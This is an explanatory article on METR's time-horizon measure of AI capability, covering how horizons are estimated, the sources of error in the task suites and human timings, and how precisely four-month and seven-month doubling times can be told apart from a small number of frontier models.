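# Fitting exponential trends to a handful of frontier AI measurements: 4-month and 7-month doubling times

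## What a doubling time says about AI capability

An AI model's *time horizon* measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete by how long they take human experts. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, a curve fitted to its results gives it a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 and had applied it to 33 models by January 2026. Most of the tasks it uses are software tasks.

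Since 2019 the horizons of the best models have grown roughly exponentially, meaning that each doubling takes about the same time, called the *doubling time*. METR fits the trend to *frontier models*, those that scored higher than every model released before them, and the doubling time depends on how far back the fit goes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time of 196 days for frontier models since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months, and 131 days, a little over four months, for those since 2023. The more recent *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

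### How METR measures a time horizon

The method starts from a *task suite*, a fixed set of tasks that both people and models attempt. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original suite of 170 tasks, now known as TH1. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023, which fail at almost anything longer. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from one minute to 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The last seven are eight-hour machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench.

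METR timed paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they did the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would the ordinary mean. For 21 tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on its researchers' estimates.

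Each model then attempted each of the same tasks about eight times inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR set the pass mark at a level of human performance.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues describe the decline for each model with a logistic curve:

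p(success) = σ( β × (log h − log t) )

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. Each model has its own h and β. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Logistic regression finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual record of successes and failures most probable.

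OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes on the original suite. Suppose its β is 0.6 with base-2 logarithms, so that one unit is one doubling of task length. Its chance of success is then 65% on a task of 55 minutes, 50% at 110 minutes and 35% at 220 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 22 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

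*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a general definition of the horizon that doesn't depend on the logistic curve, which is one way to estimate it. Let p(t) be a model's probability of success on tasks of human length t, drawn from a stated population of tasks, and assume that p(t) falls steadily as t rises. The horizon at success rate q is the length t at which p(t) = q. Any curve that describes p(t) well can be used to estimate the horizon, and the same model can have a different horizon on a different population of tasks.

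### What the hours refer to

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to two hours of unattended work by the machine. METR's reference page for the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty and adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A note on METR's site by one of the original paper's main authors calls it the amount of serial human labour that AIs can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task on METR's definition, since a thousand people could finish them in an hour. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who followed the earlier ones.

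A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks mostly reflects a mix of tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails, rather than an even chance on each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

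METR bases its task lengths on how long capable professionals take when they are new to the project, as a freelancer or new hire would be. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to work that an experienced employee might finish in an hour or two.

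The time horizon for software tasks also does not apply to other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly. Those for tasks that require operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A 50% success rate is low for delegation, since according to METR's note some work is worth handing over only at 98% or more. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. Even if a model needs help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take more human labour to fix.

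### From exponential growth to a straight line

On an ordinary chart, a quantity that doubles at regular intervals hugs the bottom for most of its history and then shoots up. A logarithmic scale removes the distortion. Equal distances on it stand for equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to 16. Exponential growth adds the same height every month on such a scale, and the points fall along a straight line:

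log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

When the chart plots base-2 logarithms, each unit of height is one doubling. The *slope* b is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is its inverse, 1/b. A seven-month doubling time is a slope of about 0.14 doublings per month, and a four-month doubling time is a slope of 0.25.

The earliest and latest models in METR's original data give a rough estimate of the doubling time. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, or 6,600 seconds. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or about 11.7 doublings, in 74 months, which makes one doubling every 6.3 months. Kwa and colleagues instead fitted a line to all the frontier models by least squares, the standard method, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. They got a doubling time of 207 days,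 or 6.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Their estimate is longer because o3 lies above the fitted line.

The exponential growth in time horizons is an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons and enter only when someone plots the results. For models released up to March 2025, METR also tried a linear trend in hours and a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either.

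An error that multiplies every model's measured horizon by the same factor does not change the slope of the trend. If every horizon were ten times too long, the whole line would sit 3.3 doublings too high, but the doubling time would be the same. Similarly, the 80% horizons are several times shorter than the 50% horizons, yet they double every 204 days, compared with 207. A shared error does shift forecast dates, but by a limited amount. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement that accompanied the original paper, put the effect of a tenfold error at around two years, which matches 3.3 doublings of seven months each. With a four-month doubling time, the same error would shift dates by about 13 months.

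A doubling time is a sound description of how fast the horizon grows, but a less certain one of how fast the underlying skill grows, because each doubling of the horizon need not represent the same gain in ability. Under the logistic fit, each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks of METR's enlarged suite, TH1.1, and instead estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes and climbs close to steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. GPT-4, at about four minutes, started in the range where difficulty hardly rises.

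### Four months against seven

With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon doubles about 1.7 times a year and grows by a factor of about 3.3, compared with three doublings and a factor of eight for a four-month doubling time. In March 2025, METR said it was fairly confident in a range of one to four doublings a year, which includes both rates but also allows anything from a twofold to a sixteenfold annual increase.

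METR regards measurements on TH1.1 as unreliable beyond a horizon of 16 hours, and its figure for a month of full-time human work is 167 hours. Going from a model with a 16-hour horizon to a successor with a 167-hour horizon requires a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. That would take 13.5 months with a four-month doubling time and 24 months with a seven-month doubling time.

| Months from the start | Horizon at a 7-month doubling time | Horizon at a 4-month doubling time |
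|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 6 | 29 hours | 45 hours |
| 12 | 52 hours | 128 hours |
| 18 | 95 hours | 362 hours |
| 24 | 172 hours | 1,024 hours |

After two years the slower trend has just passed one working month and the faster one has passed six.

Each doubling takes three months longer at the 7-month rate than at the 4-month rate, so the more doublings remain before a milestone, the further apart the two forecasts are. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, 7.4 doublings short of a working month, and the two rates would have put that milestone 22 months apart. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the difference is ten months. METR's first analysis was similarly sensitive to the growth rate, and fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moved its estimate for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

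Over short periods, the four-month and seven-month trends stay close together. Their projected horizons differ by a factor of only 1.6 after six months, and by a factor of two after a little over nine months. The error on a typical single measurement has historically been a factor of about two in each direction, so measuring one new model six months later can do little to distinguish the two trends.

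## How accurate each data point is

Each point on METR's chart is an estimate, usually with an error of about a factor of two in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR reports a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes (about 3 to 12 hours). Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, models at the bottom and top of that range would be more than 14 months apart.

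### What the interval covers

METR calculates the interval with a *bootstrap*, which means re-estimating the horizon many times on randomly resampled data. Alexander Barry describes the procedure in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR. The tasks in TH1.1 fall into about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks. Each time, METR draws families at random, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from those families, and attempts from those tasks, in the same way, fits the logistic curve to the result and reads off the horizon. The interval contains the middle 95% of these horizons. Each task's weight in the fit is one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

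The interval therefore shows how different the horizon might have been if METR had collected other tasks of the same kind and repeated the runs. It assumes that the human time for each task is exact and that the logistic curve is correct, so errors in either add uncertainty that the interval doesn't include.

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of error, larger than any choice in the analysis, and estimates that its effect is often a factor of two in either direction. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and they also vary in topic and messiness, so the kind of task that happens to be common at a given length strongly affects the horizons near that length. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in the older suite, TH1. That range mattered most for the leading models of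 2025.

A few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially, as happened with Opus 4.6. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 and keeps the rest private. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench's machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 solved one of these every time, after Opus 4.5 had failed it every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

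Opus 4.6 could have seen the public problems in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other optimisation problems of this type. Barry thinks the scores are probably legitimate and that a handful of tasks can have this much influence.

Some of the error is common to all models, because they all attempt the same tasks. If the suite is too easy, every horizon comes out too long. The error bars for comparing two models are therefore a bit smaller than those for each model alone, according to METR's Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Kwa also had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was three and a half hours or six and a half.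 *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong critique, called METR's intervals "egregious". METR's side agreed that they are large, but replied that the differences between models are generally significant because most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite.

### Errors in the task lengths

METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of tasks without usable timings at 29% across the whole suite, so timings are missing much more often for long tasks, the range where the newest models' horizons lie.

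Barry measured how noisy both kinds of length are. He used tasks that several people completed to see how much timings vary between people, and tasks with both an advance estimate and a later timing to see how good the estimates were. About 80% of single timings fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates within a factor of four. Under Barry's noise model, 80% of averages over four successful attempts fall within a factor of about 1.6. Averaging doesn't help with tasks that nobody has timed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR lists the easy version of the contributor's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at ten.

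Random errors of this size also bias the horizons of the best models upward. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated their length, so the longest tasks are probably shorter on average than their labels. A model that solves them then gets a horizon that is too long. Barry estimated the effect in two ways. Capping the length of every task at eight hours cut the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Barry also added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no error. For Opus 4.6, this gave seven hours 38 minutes instead of 12 hours. Barry's rough estimate for frontier models is a reduction of about 30%, but anything from no reduction to 60% remains possible.

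For models before Opus 4.5, the same correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon. An error that lengthens only the newest horizons makes growth look faster than it was. Kwa reports a related concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to overestimate or underestimate how much progress accelerated in 2025.

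Other ways of handling the human times would raise the horizons. METR discards failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task's length. However, someone who gives up after six hours has still shown that the task can take more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted failed attempts this way, which raised horizons by 28–47%. Kwa estimates that using the ordinary mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25%. But timing top engineers, such as the staff of AI labs, would shorten the horizons, because they would be faster than the professionals METR hired.

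ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. An error shared by all the human times would matter more. If it were as large as the typical spread between one person and another, it would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a separate reanalysis, also treats the human times as exact. It warns that its intervals are too narrow as a result and that this "could be a big deal". The 14% widening suggests that random errors in the human times have a fairly small effect, at least on METR's own intervals.

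ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the measured times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical professional's, and the newest models' horizons would be underestimated. Overestimating how long the long tasks take would bias the horizons in the opposite direction, and nobody has published the data needed to tell which bias is larger.

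### The shape of the success curve

The logistic curve fits poorly for very short tasks. It predicts near-certain success, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. For example, the curve might predict a 99.9% success rate on a group of tasks where the model achieves 90%. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes assigning such a low probability to failures that occur, so even a few of them flatten the whole fitted curve. A flatter curve reaches 80% success at shorter tasks and 50% at longer ones. The data do little to constrain the curve at the long end, because TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

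Barry demonstrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Although this improved the model's results, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then fitted 11 alternatives. One caps the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, another uses the same steepness β for every model, and several assume no particular formula for the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives shortened the 50% horizon by up to 35% and lengthened the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, Barry refitted each one without a given family of tasks and checked how well it predicted the model's results on that family. The version with a common β did best, evidently because estimating a separate β for each model adds more noise than information. With the common β, Barry's figures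 imply a horizon for Opus 4.6 of a little over eight hours, a third less than the published one.

These corrections overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. After Barry adjusted for noise in the task lengths, the curves that still produced an estimate put Opus 4.6's horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. Also leaving out the public tasks lowered the range to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, around the bottom of METR's interval. Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers. Still, most plausible changes to the analysis shorten Opus 4.6's horizon, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for this suite.

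METR has also had to correct a mistake in its fitting procedure. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure penalized large values of β, a technique called *regularization*, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Strong models succeed on most of the suite, and for them a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long. The horizons of weak models tended to be too short. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* reported METR's original figure for Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours, with an interval from six to nearly 98 hours. The corrected figure of 12 hours is about 17% lower. The mistake was small compared with the interval, but it made the newest models look better relative to the oldest, which would steepen a fitted trend.

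### The ceiling of the suite

As models improve, the suite has fewer tasks that they fail. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Estimating a 50% horizon requires tasks across the range of lengths where a model goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, and the suite has almost no tasks in the upper part of that range for Opus 4.6.

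This explains the lopsided interval. The lower limit of 5.3 hours is a little less than half the estimate, a ratio similar to that for earlier models. The upper limit of 66 hours is five and a half times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task. Some of the resampled suites contain few of the tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, so their curves reach 50% only at task lengths far beyond the data. The results are decent evidence that the model's horizon is more than a few hours, but very weak evidence about how much more.

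METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes TH1.1 as "nearly saturated" a month after its release. In its reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, METR concedes that the horizon of Opus 4.6 is too long for it to measure accurately. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it announced that its measurements are not reliable above 16 hours. A point above that limit shows that a model is very capable, but its height is of little use for estimating the rate of growth.

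### Measuring the same models twice

METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026 and measured some models on both, which gives a rare direct test of how accurate the points are. The update removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73. Most of the removed or changed tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR assigned new human completion times to 26 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets, as METR published them before the March correction.

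| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

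(Kwa and colleagues' figure of about 110 minutes for o3, also on TH1, is higher than the 94 minutes here.)

The additional long tasks made the newest measurements more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1. METR says that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, and the only exception in this table is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which falls just below. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the intervals describe how much the estimates might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 come from TH1, 102 of them unchanged. With so much overlap, the estimates should have moved much less than the intervals allow.

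The direction of the changes matters more than their size. The horizon estimates fell for the two GPT-4 versions and rose for all the later models in the table. On TH1, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4, or four doublings. On TH1.1 it is 59 times as long, or almost six doublings. These two models' estimates changed the most, so the comparison is extreme, but it shows that errors don't always cancel when comparing models. A new selection of tasks can widen the gaps between models across the whole scale, and here it also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023.

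METR believes the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection criteria. It considers TH1.1 the better suite overall, and it may well be right. But there is no fixed population of software tasks that could be used to check which of the two growth rates is correct.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To isolate the effect, it ran five models on the TH1 tasks with both systems. On Inspect, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, and both models had significantly lower success rates than on Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold was slightly better for these two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes, without a statistically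 significant difference in its success rate. On the new tasks, three models had almost the same horizons on both systems. METR concludes that most of the overall change came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share from the software. Still, the Sonnet 4.5 result suggests that rerunning a model on the same tasks can change its horizon by a third.

### Where human time says little about difficulty

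All of this assumes that a task gets steadily harder for AI as it takes people longer. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption when they re-estimated the horizons in October 2026. They started from the version of the logistic fit with a common β and replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each AI has its own ability α, and the same function f converts a task's human time t into its difficulty for every AI. The function can take any shape, as long as it never falls as t rises. If f is a straight line, the fit is the usual logistic one. A second, fuller model gives every task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allows for tasks in the same family being alike and for repeated attempts giving the same result. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts by one AI at one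 task were all successes or all failures, while the usual fit predicts about 60%.

Estimated difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small gain in ability can move an AI's horizon across most of that range.

To check that the bend wasn't just a quirk of the sample, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a fit to the other four. Both of their models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For most individual AIs, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence for the bend comes from the pooled results.

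Nguyen and Fithian's revised horizons, which they present as a chart, differ most from METR's between two and 30 minutes. The estimates for six AIs with horizons of two to 15 minutes change substantially, and some move outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new success curves nearly coincide. The revision therefore moves the points for the GPT-4 generation but leaves the latest points roughly where they were. In the revised results, an AI with a four-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon also have similar chances of success on tasks of all other lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

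The leading models crossed the flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025. On TH1.1, both versions of GPT-4 have horizons of about three and a half minutes. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, is at five or six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is at 60 minutes. This crossing might look like a speed-up in AI progress, though Nguyen and Fithian do not argue this and say explicitly that they do not challenge the exponential growth of the horizons.

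If difficulty rises little with task length between two and 30 minutes, the time horizon could in principle grow faster across that range without AI ability improving any faster. Suppose that ability rises at a constant rate and that the horizon doubles every seven months outside that range. Going from two minutes to 30 is 3.9 doublings, which would normally take 27 months. If it required only a quarter of the usual gain in ability, it would take about seven months, and the horizon would appear to double every seven or eight weeks before returning to the old rate. A trend line that started shortly before the horizon reached two minutes would then overestimate growth after it passed 30.

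There are two reasons to doubt that this explains the recent growth on METR's chart. First, METR fits a straight line using each model's results on tasks of every length, so the flat stretch has limited influence on its horizons. Second, Nguyen and Fithian found that the abilities α from their fuller model, after rescaling, almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons for frontier AIs (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). They suggest that METR's method may inadvertently measure ability instead of a true time horizon. If so, the distortion mainly affects the revised horizons, and a speed-up on METR's chart is also a speed-up in ability as measured by Nguyen and Fithian's model.

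The timing is also wrong for a flat stretch, which should produce fast growth while models cross it and slower growth afterwards. From the first GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizons on TH1.1 doubled about every 5.7 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when the leading models were already past the 30-minute mark, they doubled about every 3.7 months. Cutting Opus 4.5's horizon by 20%, the most that the March correction removed from any recent model, would lengthen that doubling time to 4.3 months. Rates calculated from two uncertain points are rough, but these show no sign of the slowdown that a flat stretch would cause.

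Nobody knows the shape of f beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks, and they think it quite plausible that the curve has further flat or steep parts, which the usual logistic fit would not reveal. METR's next suite, TH2, adds much longer tasks, so it will need the same check.

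## Fitting a line to ten or fifteen points

METR calculates a doubling time from test results in two stages. It first reduces more than a thousand runs by each model to a single horizon, then fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of those horizons by release date. Moss, whose reanalysis replaces both stages with a single statistical model, still calls METR's version "good modeling". The second stage uses only one number per model, so it doesn't account for how uncertain each horizon is, and Claude Opus 4.6 counts as much as a model with a far narrower interval. Kwa and colleagues also tried weighted least squares, which can give precise points more influence, and found that it made little difference to the trend.

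### From a table of models to a doubling time

A small public dataset is enough to follow every step. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. It replaces the logistic curve with *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer.

The first step is to keep only the frontier models, those with a longer horizon than every earlier model in the list. This keeps 12 of the 18 and removes the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The second step is to take the base-2 logarithm of each remaining horizon.

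| Model | Days after GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon | Residual (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 3.1 | 1.63 | +0.83 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 392 | 3.7 | 1.89 | −1.68 |
| GPT-4o | 426 | 8.5 | 3.09 | −0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 464 | 14.5 | 3.86 | −0.22 |
| o1-preview | 548 | 46.5 | 5.54 | +0.87 |
| o1 | 632 | 60 | 5.91 | +0.65 |
| o3 | 764 | 96 | 6.58 | +0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 800 | 102 | 6.67 | +0.23 |
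| GPT-5 | 877 | 108 | 6.75 | −0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 980 | 120 | 6.91 | −0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 222 | 7.79 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,003 | 372 | 8.54 | +0.66 |

The third step is the least-squares fit. With t for the release date, y for the logarithm of the horizon, and t̄ and ȳ for their means, the slope is

b = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

The mean date is day 656, at the end of December 2024. The top of the fraction is 7,178 and the bottom is 1,017,562, so the slope is 0.00705 doublings per day. Inverting the slope gives a doubling time of 142 days, or 4.7 months. The final column of the table shows the residuals, the distances of the points from this line.

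Because the formula multiplies each height by its distance from the mean date, models near the middle of the window hardly affect the slope and those at the ends affect it a lot. GPT-4 came out more than a year before any other model in the table and supplies 42% of the formula's denominator. Halving GPT-4's horizon would shorten the doubling time from 142 days to 130, and doubling the horizon would lengthen the doubling time to 156 days. METR's interval for GPT-4, 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, allows errors of about that size.

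### How precise the slope is

If the points scatter independently around a true straight line, the standard error of the slope is

SE = s / √( Σ (t − t̄)² )

Here s, the typical size of a residual, is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − 2, where n is the number of points. In the table above, s is 0.81 doublings, so a typical model lies a factor of about 1.8 above or below the line. The standard error is 0.00081 doublings per day. With 12 points, a 95% range extends 2.23 standard errors either way, which gives a doubling time of 113 to 190 days, or 3.7 to 6.2 months. Seven months is slightly outside that range.

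For n points spread evenly over a window of length L, the sum in the denominator is roughly nL²/12. The standard error is therefore inversely proportional to the length of the window, but only to the square root of the number of points. Doubling the window halves the error, while halving it within the same window would take four times as many models.

Suppose the true doubling time is four months, a slope of 0.25 doublings per month, and s is 0.6, which is somewhat less scatter than in the data above. Twelve evenly spaced points over 24 months are 2.18 months apart, and their squared distances from the mean date add up to 681. The standard error of the slope is therefore 0.6 / √681 = 0.023. Multiplying by 2.23 gives a margin of 0.051 on either side of the slope. The resulting range, 0.199 to 0.301 doublings per month, corresponds to doubling times from 5.0 down to 3.3 months.

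With six points over 12 months, the sum of squares is only 101 and the standard error is 0.060. The multiplier also rises to 2.78, because six points give a poorer estimate of s. Slopes from 0.084 to 0.416 are compatible with the data. The table gives the ranges for a fit whose slope happens to equal the true rate.

| Points | Window | Standard error (doublings per month) | 95% range for the doubling time |
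|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 months | 0.023 | 3.3 to 5.0 months |
| 6 | 24 months | 0.030 | 3.0 to 6.0 months |
| 12 | 12 months | 0.046 | 2.8 to 6.8 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 0.060 | 2.4 to 11.9 months |

Six models over two years give a narrower range for the doubling time than 12 models over one. In practice, the number of models depends on the length of the window, because AI companies release frontier models at a certain pace. Halving the window therefore also removes about half the points, and the standard error goes up by a factor of 2.6. In this example, two years of data would comfortably rule out a seven-month doubling time, while one year would leave it well inside the range. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their faster trend for 2024 and 2025 because it rested on only seven frontier models.

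Short windows also make the estimated doubling time depend heavily on the newest model. With 12 horizons over 24 months, a factor-of-two error in the last one, which is normal for a single model, changes the estimate from 4.0 months to 3.7 or 4.3. With six horizons over 12 months, the same error changes it to 3.2 or 5.3.

METR's published intervals for the doubling time come from the bootstrap instead. Kwa and colleagues fitted a new line to the horizons from each of 10,000 resamples, so their interval reflects how much the slope depends on the choice of tasks, with the list of models held fixed. The formula estimates the slope's uncertainty from the scatter of models around the line. For the period since 2023, the TH1.1 estimate is 131 days, with a bootstrap interval of 107 to 161 days. Like the formula's interval, this excludes seven months, so both calculations support the faster rate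 for this period.

### Why the points hold less information than the formula assumes

The formula treats each model as independent evidence about the trend, but the same few companies build successive models, often by extending an earlier one, and the models attempt the same tasks. If TH1's 14 tasks between one and four hours long happened to suit AI unusually well, the measurements for the leading models of 2025 would all have been too high, and fitting a line to many models from that year would have done little to cancel the error.

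The added uncertainty depends on how strongly neighbouring residuals are correlated. If their correlation were 0.5 and faded with distance, the slope in the example of 12 points over 24 months would be 1.4 times as uncertain, and the range for the doubling time would widen from 3.3–5.0 months to 3.1–5.7. In the data from Gulyas, three models in a row are below the line in spring 2024, and the next four are above it. The overall correlation between neighbours is only about 0.1, but 12 points are too few to distinguish 0.1 from 0.5.

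A model enters the trend only if it sets a record, so it is more likely to get in if METR has overestimated its horizon than if METR has underestimated it. Records would therefore rise even without progress. If 12 equally capable models differed only by random errors of 0.6 doublings, the best result so far would climb on average by about one doubling between the first model and the twelfth. When real progress over the same period amounts to six doublings, these errors matter less, because most new models would beat the old ones anyway.

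Keeping only the record-setting models can make growth look slower. A fit to all 18 models gives a doubling time of 130 days, the figure Gulyas reports, compared with 142 days for the 12 record-setters. The main reason is that Claude 3 Opus and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 came early in the window and scored below the original GPT-4. Including them lowers the start of the line and makes it steeper.

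Small measurement errors can also change which models qualify. Claude Opus 4 beats o3 in the table above, with 102 minutes against 96. On METR's TH1.1 estimates, o3 has 121 minutes and Opus 4 has 101, so Opus 4 sets no record.

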